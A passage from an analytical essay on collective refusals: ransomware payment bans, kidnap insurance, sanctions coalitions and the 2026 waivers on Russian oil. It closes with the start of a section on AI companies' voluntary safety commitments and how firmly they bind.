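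Since July 2022, Florida has barred state agencies, counties and municipalities from paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand. The law doesn't name school districts. Its wording is broad enough to cover demands over stolen files. The bodies it covers must also report a ransomware attack within 12 hours of discovering it. The law would have barred Riviera Beach and Lake City from paying the ransoms they paid in 2019.

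No one seems to have convincingly measured how either law affected attacks or payments. A single state's public bodies suffer few attacks, and the number of attacks was changing nationwide. Before the bans, many towns did not have to tell anyone they had paid. A useful study would compare similar cities in neighbouring states before and after the bans, and would need attack reports from both sides of the border.

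Individual cases show that criminals still attacked despite the bans. In 2024 the RansomHub gang stole files from Florida's health department and published them when the state didn't pay. Publication may help the state in the long run by showing other gangs that Florida won't pay, but it did nothing for the patients whose files were exposed.

North Carolina's ban on ransom payments applied to schools but not to the company that stored their pupils' records. In December 2024 a hacker broke into that company, PowerSchool, which served schools across the state, and it paid to have the stolen data deleted. The payment did not work. In May 2025 extortionists contacted school districts in North Carolina and elsewhere with data from the same theft.

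### Britain's offence for insurers

The United Kingdom has banned some payments for much longer. Giving money to terrorists was already a crime there when the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 made it an offence for an insurer to reimburse a ransom that it knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, was paid to meet a terrorist demand. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Insurers may still reimburse ransoms paid to ordinary criminals, including pirates.

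This offence avoids much of the Colombian difficulty. The person at risk of prosecution is a claims manager, often handling the claim weeks after the hostage has come home. A threat of prison is far more likely to influence a claims manager than it is to influence a frightened relative. An employer who knows that nobody will reimburse the ransom may refuse to pay it.

The law's effect on kidnapping is hard to isolate, because the British government already refused to pay terrorists and few Britons are kidnapped in any year. If the law keeps an insurer from taking part, the employer may lose the experienced negotiators who come with the policy and, in desperation, might offer too much.

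### The plan of December 2026

Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary of Britain's new plan, sets out the three measures on which the government had consulted: a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and critical national infrastructure (organisations the country depends on, such as power stations), a "payment prevention regime" for everyone else, and a duty to report attacks.

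Under the payment prevention regime, a company that wanted to pay a ransom would have had to notify officials first, and they could have blocked the payment if it would have broken sanctions law. The government committed to developing this scheme in 2025, but *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the announcement of 3 December 2026 did not mention it. Victims outside the ban will now disclose a payment only after making it. Officials had hoped to require all victims to report attacks, but only medium and large organisations will have to, within 72 hours of discovering an attack and again after 28 days.

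Reporting a payment afterwards can't stop it, but it does give investigators information and make secret payments riskier. Payments that break sanctions are already illegal, but Martin notes that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

The ban itself has survived. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) lists hospitals, councils, schools, power stations and transport hubs among the organisations the government will bar from paying ransoms. Zorz, citing the BBC, adds that organisations that pay will face penalties including fines, and that the ban will cover attacks in which criminals only steal data, which avoids the gap in North Carolina's wording.

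None of this was law yet, KBY Technologies' *UK Ransomware Payment Ban* noted on the day of the announcement. The government intends to include the ban in a National Security Bill. A year before the announcement, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had promised "national security exemptions", according to Rankiteo's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions*. The new announcement does not specify who could use one or on what grounds. It is also unclear how far the ban will extend to the private suppliers that public bodies depend on.

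The government will tell organisations if they count as critical infrastructure but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. This undermines the ban's main purpose, which is to deter attacks, because a gang can guess that a hospital is barred from paying but may not know whether a water-treatment contractor is. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell which organisations it covers, and a government spokesperson did not respond.

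Zorz describes a 2025 workshop at RUSI where some of the 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry, doubted that a ban would much reduce attacks, because most gangs attack whatever network they can get into. Participants also thought that British victims were probably less than a tenth of the world's total. If the share is 5% and the ban covers a fifth of those victims, full compliance would cost the gangs about 1% of their income. Other countries would have to pass similar bans before gangs lost much money.

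### What a hospital can do if it cannot pay

The most serious objection concerns hospitals. In June 2024 a gang called Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and King's College Hospital later found that a delayed blood test had contributed to a patient's death. A manager who believed that paying would restore the tests a week earlier could make the same necessity argument that the Colombian court accepted.

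That belief may often be wrong. In 2021 the Conti gang attacked Ireland's health service and, after the government refused to pay, handed over the decryption key for free. Even with the key, the service needed about four months to restore all its servers. As in Baltimore, a victim that paid would still have much of the repair work to do.

Exempting hospitals would invite attacks on them, but if the government refuses every exemption, some managers may pay in secret. In Professional Security's *UK government measures to tackle ransomware*, Kev Breen of the security company Immersive says that if the choice is between recovering quickly by paying and not recovering at all, "the temptation may be to pay and simply not report it". Hospitals employ many people and answer to public auditors, so a large payment would be harder for them to hide than for a family, though a payment through a supplier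 would be easier to hide.

Funding recovery would weaken the objection more than either choice. The announcement includes £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks, but most of those businesses can still pay ransoms under the ban. The announcement includes no fund for the hospitals and councils that must now bear the full cost of refusing.

### How kidnap insurers hold ransoms down

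Anja Shortland, an economist at King's College London, found that kidnap insurers have kept most criminal ransoms fairly low and predictable, even though a gang can ask for more if it knows that an insurer will cover the ransom. In *Kidnap: Inside the Ransom Business* (2019), she describes a market of around twenty firms that insure or reinsure nearly all kidnapping risk. Most of them are connected to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate insurers do business.

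A kidnap insurance policy must stay secret, and the insurer can cancel it if the customer reveals it, so the kidnappers should not know that their victim is insured. The insurer reimburses the ransom only after it is paid, so the family or employer has to find the cash first, which limits what they can offer. The insurer also provides a specialist adviser who knows what similar gangs in the area have recently accepted.

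The adviser usually tells the family to bargain slowly and raise its offer by smaller and smaller amounts, for example from $50,000 to $75,000, then $85,000, then $90,000. The kidnappers learn that waiting longer will bring them very little. In the Sardinian model, the gang prefers to settle once the daily increase in the offer is small enough. A large early offer would lead the gang to expect more and hold out, as the Casellas discovered after paying a billion lire.

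The insurers have a common interest in this discipline, since one unusually large ransom raises what kidnappers in that region expect from everyone. If an overpayment adds $10 million to the whole market's future claims, an insurer with a twentieth of the business bears $500,000 of it, a much larger share than Baltimore's 1 in 1,400. The rest falls on its competitors. Insurers and their advisers exchange information about settlements, so they soon learn who has overpaid. They also depend on one another for reinsurance and future business, and a firm or adviser known for careless payments can lose both.

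These insurers limit how much their customers pay and how quickly, but never promise to refuse. Shortland reports that about 97% of insured hostages survive. Much of that is probably due to the kind of kidnapping involved, since gangs that want cash have little reason to kill a hostage whose employer is bargaining in good faith. Still, these limits are much easier for a member under pressure to follow than a no-concessions policy, which may be why the system has lasted. It also gives kidnappers a steady income, so it can control ransom prices but not end kidnapping.

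The discipline has limits. Somali pirates who seized ships in the late 2000s pushed average ransoms up to about $5 million by 2010. Shipowners lost money every day a vessel and its cargo sat idle, so many preferred to pay more and settle sooner. Governments can damage the system even more, as the ransoms paid to al-Qaeda suggest, because they can pay large sums and want to bring a citizen home before the news coverage gets worse.

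### Why cyber insurance is different

A ransomware victim is more like the shipowner than the hostage's family. A company that cannot use its computers may lose $1 million a day. Ten days of bargaining to reduce the ransom by $2 million would then cost the company $10 million in lost business. Cyber policies often cover that lost business as well as the ransom, so the insurer also gains by settling quickly.

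The best data on ransom size come from *Ransomware Economics* (Tom Meurs and colleagues, 2023), which studied 481 attacks in the Netherlands that victims had reported to the police or taken to an incident-response company. Insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but when they did pay, they paid about 2.8 times as much. RUSI's *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (2023) likewise found no compelling evidence that insured victims were much more likely to pay.

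The difference in price is large enough to suggest that insurers do not control ransoms here as they do in kidnapping. It does not prove that insurance raises ransoms, because companies that buy it may have more to lose in ways the researchers could not measure. But gangs do look for insurance. The group behind a program called HardBit asked victims how much cover they had so that it could set its demand within the limit. A kidnap insurer would treat such a disclosure as grounds for cancelling the policy, but a gang already inside a company's network can search for the policy document without the victim's help.

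Backups made a much bigger difference to whether the Dutch victims paid at all. Those who could restore their files from a backup were about 27 times less likely to pay. Insurers can require working backups before they sell a policy, which may reduce payments more than anything they do during the negotiation.

Insurers could also refuse to cover ransoms. In 2021, the French insurer AXA stopped selling new policies with that cover in France. If only one insurer does this, customers can buy the cover elsewhere, so ending it across the market would take an agreement among insurers or a law. In 2023, France adopted a law that is milder than a ban. It lets insurers reimburse losses from a cyberattack, including a ransom, only if the victim files a complaint with the authorities within 72 hours of learning of the attack. Victims who pay in secret lose the insurance money, which gives them an incentive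 to report the attack that a threat of punishment cannot provide.

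## Sanctions coalitions: enforcement, exemptions and the lead country's own waivers

When AXA stopped selling new ransom cover in France, customers could still buy it from a competitor. A state under sanctions can likewise look for other trading partners, and a sanctions coalition tries to leave it with as few as possible.

Each member carries out the joint refusal through its own laws, so each can also grant exceptions. One kind of exception, a general licence, lets anyone make a particular type of deal. The lead country may also threaten foreign companies that keep trading with the target, as the United States did in 1996 with laws against investing in Cuba, Iran and Libya.

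### Why members are tempted to trade

In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later the other main exporters (Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, the EU's predecessor) promised to limit their own sales and not to exploit the American embargo.

The promise soon failed, as Drezner (2000) recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina's agriculture minister announced that the country would not take part. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980, and President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

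All these governments opposed the invasion and thought they would benefit if the Soviet Union suffered for it. But as the political scientist Lisa Martin has pointed out, joining a coalition is more attractive when more countries take part, so one departure can cause others.

Suppose five exporters pledge not to sell to a target, and each member gains 1 point for every other member. Refusing to sell costs them 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 points. With all five taking part, each gains 4, so everyone stays. Then the target offers a premium worth 1 point to one of the two members with a cost of 3.5. Its cost rises to 4.5, and it leaves. The other four now gain only 3 each, so the second member with a cost of 3.5 leaves too. The gain falls to 2, so the member with a cost of 2.5 leaves, and the last two then leave in turn for the same reason.

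A side payment of slightly more than half a point to the first member would have kept all five in. Threatening to punish it would be less convincing, because once it has left, punishing it means giving up trade with another country, and the remaining members may no longer want to do that.

Private companies can also undermine sanctions that their governments support. After the United Nations banned trade with Serbia in 1992, more than a thousand trucks a week crossed between Serbia and Macedonia, according to a newspaper report that Drezner cites. Inspectors can reduce this kind of smuggling, but they cannot stop a government from changing its policy.

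### Whether a coalition works better than one country

Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) used statistics on past cases and histories of individual disputes to study why countries join sanctions. She found that countries cooperated more when an international organisation was involved and when the lead country visibly bore heavy costs. A government that has given up its own exports is less likely to drop the sanctions a month later, so other countries risk less by joining.

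Drezner tested whether this cooperation makes the target give in, using a list of sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott had compiled the list and graded how much other countries helped the lead country. Drezner graded the target's concessions from zero to four, with more credit for giving way on a major demand. He estimated how cooperation affected these concessions, allowing for the cost of the sanctions to each side, their earlier relations and any outside help for the target.

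The concession scores in the table below combine Drezner's estimates for cooperation and for an organisation's support. A higher score means larger concessions are more likely, but the units have no meaning of their own.

| Help from other countries | Cases | Share of target's trade with the coalition | Cost to target, % of national income | Score without an organisation | Score with an organisation |
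|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18% | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Minor | 24 | 20% | 1.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Modest | 15 | 38% | 2.1 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Significant | 10 | 56% | 3.6 | −2.4 | −0.1 |

Larger coalitions did more economic damage, but without an organisation's support they won smaller concessions than a country acting alone. With that support, concessions were larger when there was more cooperation. Even then, the scores suggest that a coalition did better than a single country only if it had at least modest help from others. The last column is rough, because an organisation backed the sanctions in only 24 cases and the separate effect of its backing was not statistically significant.

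Drezner found little support for several explanations of this pattern. One was that coalitions form mainly over disputes in which the target will never give way, but he found no significant link between cooperation and territorial disputes or hostile relations. Another was that members find it so hard to agree on their demands that they cannot compromise later. He expected this problem to be worst in sanctions over violated sovereignty, but those did not last longer than others. Smuggling did not seem to be the main problem either, since targets lost more when coalitions were larger.

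He concluded that sanctions coalitions run into trouble after the deal, when governments begin to change their minds. A target that expects this can wait. An organisation makes waiting less attractive by giving members regular proof that the others are still enforcing the sanctions, and it can pay members that are wavering, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. A government under pressure from its exporters can also tell them that it must respect the organisation's decision.

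Using newer data, Bapat and Morgan (2009) found instead that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones, as policymakers had always assumed. The data came from the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions database, which originally covered 1971 to 2000, according to Morgan, Bapat and colleagues' *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005*.

The database includes threats of sanctions. If a target gives in when several large trading partners threaten it, the coalition has succeeded before imposing anything. A list made up mostly of imposed sanctions would miss many such successes and make coalitions look weaker, just as a count of ransomware attacks misses the gangs that a pledge has deterred. The two datasets also cover different periods, so the threats may not explain the whole disagreement.

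The studies agree more than their main results suggest. Bapat and Morgan also found that the advantage of acting together depended on whether an international institution was involved and how many issues were at stake. When there are several issues, a target can try to split the coalition, for example by meeting one member's demand on trade while refusing another's on weapons.

The type of organisation may matter too. Bryan Early's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises his study with Robert Spice of 164 sanctions episodes from 1950 to 2002. They looked for countries that sharply increased their trade with the target. Members of the EU and the Arab League were much less likely to do this when their own organisation imposed the sanctions. Sanctions by the UN and two other large organisations had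 no such effect. Early and Spice argue that a small organisation can watch its members more closely and can better afford to pay those that would otherwise profit from trading.

This finding has the same weakness that von Stein's critics and supporters found in studies of treaties, because an organisation may adopt only the sanctions its members already want. Early accepts that smaller groups probably start with a stronger consensus. When the EU stayed out of sanctions, its members were especially likely to exploit them, which makes the contrast more impressive, but the EU may have stayed out of those cases because some members wanted the trade.

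### Outsiders who take over the trade

Even a loyal coalition can fail if a country outside it replaces the lost trade. Early calls such a country a "sanctions buster". It need not be hostile to the coalition, and its government may not have planned anything. Companies look for the most profitable place to supply the target from, and their business tends to concentrate in a few countries. This also suits the target, which can deal with a few large suppliers instead of searching worldwide.

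In nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, support for the target from even one sanctions-busting country made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year and the United States 7% more likely to give up, according to Cato Unbound's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014). Some of this may reflect the target itself, since a country with a large and valuable market attracts more outside traders and might be harder to coerce even without them.

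America's closest military allies were far more likely than other countries to take over the trade that American sanctions cut off. Japan, Britain, Spain, Canada and France all did business with Cuba, and the United Arab Emirates helped Iran get round American sanctions for decades. Early's *Busted Sanctions*, which covers more than 60 years of American sanctions, reaches the same conclusion about allies. Allies may expect to go unpunished because the United States has other reasons to stay on good terms with them.

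Foreign aid can also make up for lost trade. The Soviet Union and later Venezuela gave Cuba large amounts of it. Early found that when a target's aid rose by about $230 million, the chance of sanctions succeeding that year fell by 9% and the chance of them failing rose by 41%. But aid makes the target dependent on whoever provides it, and sanctions worked better when that aid declined.

### The price cap on Russian oil

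After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries, the EU and their partners tried to reduce Russia's oil income without causing a worldwide shortage. In December 2022 they introduced a price cap, initially $60 a barrel for crude oil. Vigil, in *Trump Gambled by Easing Oil Sanctions on Iran and Russia*, explains that American companies may provide services such as insurance for shipping Russian oil only if the buyer pays no more than the cap. The other coalition members applied similar rules to their own companies.

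The oil price cap was meant to make the pledge easier for members to keep. They would refuse to help Russia sell its oil above the capped price, but the oil could still reach the world market, so their refusal would not drive up their own fuel prices.

Russia responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of used tankers with obscure owners, insured in countries that did not observe the cap. These tankers cost more to use, so they are worthwhile only when the oil price is far enough above the cap. Suppose avoiding a $60 cap costs an extra $10 a barrel. If oil sells for $65, Russia earns only $5 more a barrel by ignoring the cap, which doesn't cover the extra cost. If oil rises to $100, it earns $40 more. A price cap is therefore most profitable to evade when oil is expensive, which is also when coalition members most want more oil.

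In October 2026, shadow-fleet tankers under sanctions carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, and tankers owned or insured in the G7 and its partner countries carried 37% (Wickenden, 2026, *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). The shadow fleet was also operating more openly. The number of its ships using false flags had fallen from 112 to 40 in a year, while the share of its oil carried on ships registered in Russia had risen from 6% to 47%.

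Despite evasion, the sanctions reduced what Russia earned from each barrel of oil it sold. In December 2025 Urals, Russia's main export blend, sold for less than $40 a barrel, about $25 below Brent, the international benchmark. McHugh (2026), in *U.S. lifts sanctions on Russian oil already loaded onto tankers*, attributes much of this discount to buyers in China and India, who wanted compensation for the legal risk and the trouble of arranging payment.

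Some of that oil came back to the coalition as refined fuel. Refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that use Russian crude exported €1.6 billion of fuel to countries sanctioning Russia in October 2026. Twelve shipments from such refineries reached EU ports, despite an EU ban on fuel made from Russian crude.

### Exemptions and vetoes inside the EU

When the EU banned most imports of Russian crude in 2022, it exempted oil that arrived by pipeline, mainly because landlocked Hungary and Slovakia depended on it. Both governments had to vote for the ban before it could take effect, so the exemption probably made the agreement possible. But the two countries paid nothing to use the exemption and it had no fixed end date, so they had little financial reason to find another supplier. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an escape clause has to cost something, or members will use it even when they could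 manage without it.

Members can weaken a joint refusal without breaking its rules, as EU countries did with Russian natural gas. In 2026 the EU began to ban short-term contracts for Russian liquefied natural gas. Over the next six months, imports were only 1.2% lower than a year earlier. Wickenden found that deliveries had mostly shifted from some members to others. In October, Belgium received none for the third month in a row, while Spain, which had received none in September, took 138,000 tonnes. The EU was still the world's third-largest buyer of Russian fossil fuels.

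Each renewal of the sanctions gave members another chance to seek concessions. Until June 2026, the EU had to renew its economic sanctions every six months by a unanimous vote, so any of its 27 members could threaten to let them expire. The German broadcaster ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) reports that members agreed to a 12-month renewal for the first time after a change of government in Hungary. Bulgaria was already blocking the next sanctions package. Euronews' *Chaotic sanctions negotiations expose cracks in EU front versus Russia* (2026) reports that a series of veto threats had left that package "significantly watered down" by the time members agreed on it in July.

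A separate list of sanctions on individuals was due to expire in September. Machová (2026) reports in *EU se neshodla na prodloužení sankcí proti ruským občanům, proti bylo Slovensko* that only Slovakia opposed a 12-month renewal. With a day left, Slovakia was still demanding that the EU remove two Russian businessmen, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, from the list.

Accounts differ on France's role. Euronews' *French-Slovak veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) describes a joint veto with Slovakia. Kenyon (2026) writes in *Slovakia Blocks EU Russia Sanctions Rollover* that France supported the renewal and offered to drop Usmanov from the sanctions list as a compromise. The ambassadors extended the list by one week to continue negotiating.

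The expiry date gives an objector so much power because sanctions lapse unless every member agrees to renew them, so Slovakia could end them by withholding its vote. If sanctions stayed in force until every member agreed to lift them, its refusal would have changed nothing. Some governments might never have accepted sanctions without an expiry date, though, since they would have risked being unable to get out. Renewing every 12 months instead of every six is a compromise that halves the opportunities for a veto.

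### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, and Brent crude rose from about $73 a barrel on the eve of the war to more than $120. Higher fuel prices threatened the president's party in November's midterm elections, so the United States was under acute pressure to allow more Russian oil onto the market, which might lower prices.

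The US Treasury responded with a series of general licences:

| Issued | Russian oil covered | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Crude already at sea, for Indian buyers and ports | After 30 days |
| 12 March | Crude and fuel loaded by that date, for most buyers | 11 April |
| April | Oil already loaded onto tankers | 16 May |
| May | Seaborne crude | 17 June |
| 9 October | Diesel, including imports into the United States | Early April 2027 |

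The 12 March licence covered oil on tankers that were themselves under sanctions. Vigil notes that it included no price limit or reporting requirement, so it effectively suspended the price cap on these cargoes for American companies. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the licence "narrowly tailored" and "short-term".

The United States issued its waiver openly, and its partners objected in public. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that six members of the G7 had told President Donald Trump that "this is not the right signal to send", McHugh reports. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that it was no time to relax the sanctions. Britain ruled out loosening its own (Shakil and Bryanski, 2026, *US issues 30-day sanctions waiver for purchase of Russian oil at sea*). The partners could do little more, because the coalition had no penalty for members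 that issued their own exemptions, and the United States was the member best able to punish others.

The first general waiver had a stated purpose and a short term, as a good escape clause should. But the United States did not need its partners' consent to issue or renew it, and gave them nothing in return. In April Bessent said he would not renew the licence, then issued a new one two days later. He told senators that more than ten of the countries most vulnerable to the energy shortage had asked for it, according to *U.S. allows Russia oil sales waiver to expire despite tight market* (Dlouhy, 2026). India and Indonesia were among those lobbying for more time. The new licence lapsed on 16 May, but the government issued another before the end of the month.

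By June, oil was moving through the strait again. At a G7 summit, Trump said the United States would soon be able to restore sanctions "because the oil is now flowing". The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reports that the licence ended the next day. If nothing more had happened, this would have been a fairly good example of a member using an exception in an emergency and then returning to the agreement.

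### The diesel deal before the midterms

On 9 October, less than four weeks before the elections, Trump announced that Russia would supply more than 300,000 tonnes of diesel to American and world markets, which is less than Americans consume in a day. The same day, the Treasury issued a licence that allowed buyers to bring Russian diesel into the United States itself. It would last about six months, much longer than the earlier waivers. Three Democratic senators said the licence weakened the pressure on Moscow, according to *U.S. authorizes Russian diesel transactions through April 2027* (2026).

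The following week Trump waived the main penalties in the Lindsey Graham Act, a new sanctions law, including tariffs on major importers of Russian energy. He had signed the law 28 days earlier, and the penalties were two days from taking effect (YAC News, *Trump neutralises US Russia sanctions law*, 2026). The Treasury also extended until April 2027 its licences for dealings with companies owned by the Russian oil producer Lukoil (Lester, *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*, 2026).

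The administration argued that the relief would make Russia more willing to negotiate an end to the war. The International Bar Association's *Ukraine war* adds that Trump also wanted to show voters he was dealing with high oil prices. The blog Mr. Sanctions (2026), in *October 9, 2026*, noted that the licence would outlast the elections and suggested that expensive diesel at home had mattered more than denying Russia dollars. Both motives may have been real, but an emergency exception that runs well past an election looks less like a response to a temporary shortage than the 30-day licences did.

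The deal had brought no Russian diesel to US ports by 12 November, when Wickenden published the October figures, and some tankers that had seemed to be heading there had changed course. Russia had also extended its ban on diesel exports until the end of January, though it let selected companies export under quotas.

### How much the waivers earned Russia

Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in October 2026, more than in any month since December 2022. It would be easy to blame the diesel licence, but the figures point mainly to higher prices. Dividing the change in revenue by the change in volume gives a rough idea of how much more Russia received for each tonne:

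| Export | Revenue per day | Change in revenue since September | Change in volume | Implied change in revenue per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | €449 million | +19% | +6% | +12% |
| Fuel and other oil products, by sea | €85 million | +4% | −8% | +13% |
| LNG | €77 million | +3% | −4% | +7% |
| All fossil fuels | €754 million | +14% | About 0 | About +14% |

Wickenden (2026), in *September 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, had put September's revenue at €625 million a day. The later report's 14% increase implies a revised September figure of about €661 million a day, and a rise of about €93 million from that level. Crude oil accounts for about €72 million of the rise, but the October licence covered only diesel. All seaborne oil products added about €3 million, even though Russia sold less of them than in September.

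Even the larger volume of crude probably had little to do with Washington. Ukrainian drones hit the Baltic port of Ust-Luga in early September, cutting that month's shipments by 26%, and the port recovered in October.

The waivers could still have affected the price, because a buyer that no longer fears American penalties will ask for a smaller discount. In October, China bought €10.7 billion of Russian fossil fuel and India bought €6.4 billion, in each case the most in any month since at least January 2022. If Trump had let the new tariffs take effect, Chinese and Indian companies might have bought less or demanded lower prices. The October waivers may therefore have done more to prevent a fall in Russia's income than to increase it.

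The best way to separate the waiver's effect from the war's is to compare Urals with Brent. A worldwide shortage raises both prices, whereas a waiver should mainly narrow the gap between them. In mid-March, Brent was about $103 and Urals a little over $80, so the gap was at most about $23, close to the gap in December. Almost all the increase up to then came from the war. Russia's daily oil revenue was already 14% higher than in February, though the general waiver had been in force for only a day or two.

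The gap seems to have closed later in the spring. Vigil reports that Indian refiners agreed to buy about 60 million barrels at $5 to $15 above Brent. If the waiver had caused the entire change from a $23 discount to a $10 premium, it would have earned Russia about $2 billion more on those barrels. The true figure must be lower, because India was also short of Gulf oil and the premium may have included delivery costs.

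Politicians gave much more extreme estimates. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the March waiver alone could bring Russia about $10 billion. That is roughly what all 125 million barrels of Russian oil then at sea would have sold for at $80 each, so he seems to have assumed that Russia could not otherwise have sold any of them. Sergei Aleksashenko, a former Russian central bank official, expected the oil to sell even without the waiver. Bessent argued that the Russian government would gain almost nothing because it had already taxed the oil when it came out of the ground. But a higher price also benefits Russia's state-owned producers, and a better market for one cargo raises what buyers will pay for the next.

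The waivers did little for the countries that wanted cheaper fuel. Brent fell briefly after the March announcement, then passed $100 again. The sanctions had mostly changed the price and destination of Russian oil without stopping it from reaching buyers, so lifting them released few extra barrels. The United States issued a parallel waiver for Iranian oil while it was fighting Iran, with similar results. Iranian sellers withdrew their offers when they heard that relief was coming because they expected a better price.

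### Why the other members stayed

The waivers might have done more damage by weakening the coalition than by raising Russia's income. Lisa Martin argues that a lead country convinces others to join by visibly accepting costs, which the United States was openly avoiding in 2026. Federica D'Alessandra of the International Bar Association's Rule of Law Forum said that Moscow could now cite the American decision as evidence that "sanctions are negotiable". The waivers also gave Russia a reason to hold out, if Drezner is right that targets wait for coalitions to break up.

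Yet the other main members did not follow. On 12 November Britain announced new measures against Russian energy and shipping, which made it the only country to have sanctioned all ten of Russia's largest oil producers, according to Tsurkan's *UK says it's 1st country to target all of Russia's top 10* (2026). Four days later the EU sanctioned 12 people and 101 organisations for financing the war or supporting the shadow fleet (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026).

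The EU's rules probably helped. After the 12-month renewal in June, its economic sanctions were not due to expire in the autumn, so no member could threaten to end them by withholding a vote. This fits Drezner's argument about organisations and Early and Spice's finding that the EU restrains its members. The November measures also needed every government's agreement, including Slovakia's. Slovakia may have been using its veto in September more to win concessions than to end the sanctions.

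But Britain has been outside the EU since 2020, so no European vote stopped it from copying the American waivers. A better explanation is that the war threatens Britain more directly than it threatens America. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, justified the new measures by "the security of our continent". European countries get a much larger share of the benefit from weakening Russia than a city like Baltimore gets from refusing a ransom, so they might have kept the sanctions even if they had promised one another nothing.

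Staying also demanded less of Europe than it seemed to. Most EU countries had replaced Russian crude in the first year of the war, and going back to it would have done little to lower a price set on the world market. The EU had allowed exemptions or moved slowly where Russian energy was harder to replace, as with pipeline oil and LNG. Adding 101 organisations to a list is much easier for a government than giving up those imports would be. Downs and colleagues' warning about easy promises applies here, since the coalition held best where members had already made the hardest changes or had never agreed to make them.

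The pressure may return within months. The American licences for diesel and Lukoil run until April 2027, and the EU's economic sanctions come up for renewal that summer, when any member can again block their extension.

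## AI companies' safety commitments under competition

The United States could waive its own sanctions in 2026 because its partners had no way to punish it. An AI company that has promised to hold back unsafe systems can back out even more easily, because it usually wrote the promise itself and can rewrite it. The pressure on the company also builds more slowly than the pressure from a ransom demand. If it waits while rivals go ahead, it may lose some customers one month and a few researchers the next, so it is hard to tell when the promise is really being tested.

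AI companies have made two sets of joint commitments, one to the White House in 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Many have also published their own policies, which contain the actual terms on which each would stop.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Other promises covered labelling AI-made content, reporting what models can and can't do, and research on social problems. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

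Nearly all of these commitments are promises to do something. The closest to a promise to refuse is a general duty to make sure products are safe before release, but the companies did not define "safe". A company could carry out every test it had promised, find something alarming and release the model anyway.

Wang and colleagues checked the 16 companies against these promises, counting only what each had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple did worst with four (13%), though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

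The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Of the 16, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. But companies have good reason not to publish their security measures, and some of the signatories largely do not develop models. The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway.

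### The Seoul commitments

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, agreed in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. In the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later.

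The companies have made a joint pledge to refuse, but each decides for itself what it will refuse. Two companies could keep the same pledge while one sets its threshold at a model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon and the other at a model that helps an expert invent a new one.

The companies also promised to publish their thresholds and safety plans by a summit in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published by late that year. Twenty companies had signed, so several seem to have missed the deadline, though not all signatories were still building frontier models.

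The researchers scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A low score does not mean a company broke its Seoul commitments, because those did not require it to meet the standards of such industries. The researchers also assessed written frameworks, which may differ from what companies do. Higher scores were achievable, however, since a company that adopted the best practices found across all 12 would have scored 54%.

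Two of the detailed findings bear on the promise to refuse. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not say clearly who would make the final decision. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, outsiders can't show that it broke its promise by continuing development.

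### Late and missing safety reports

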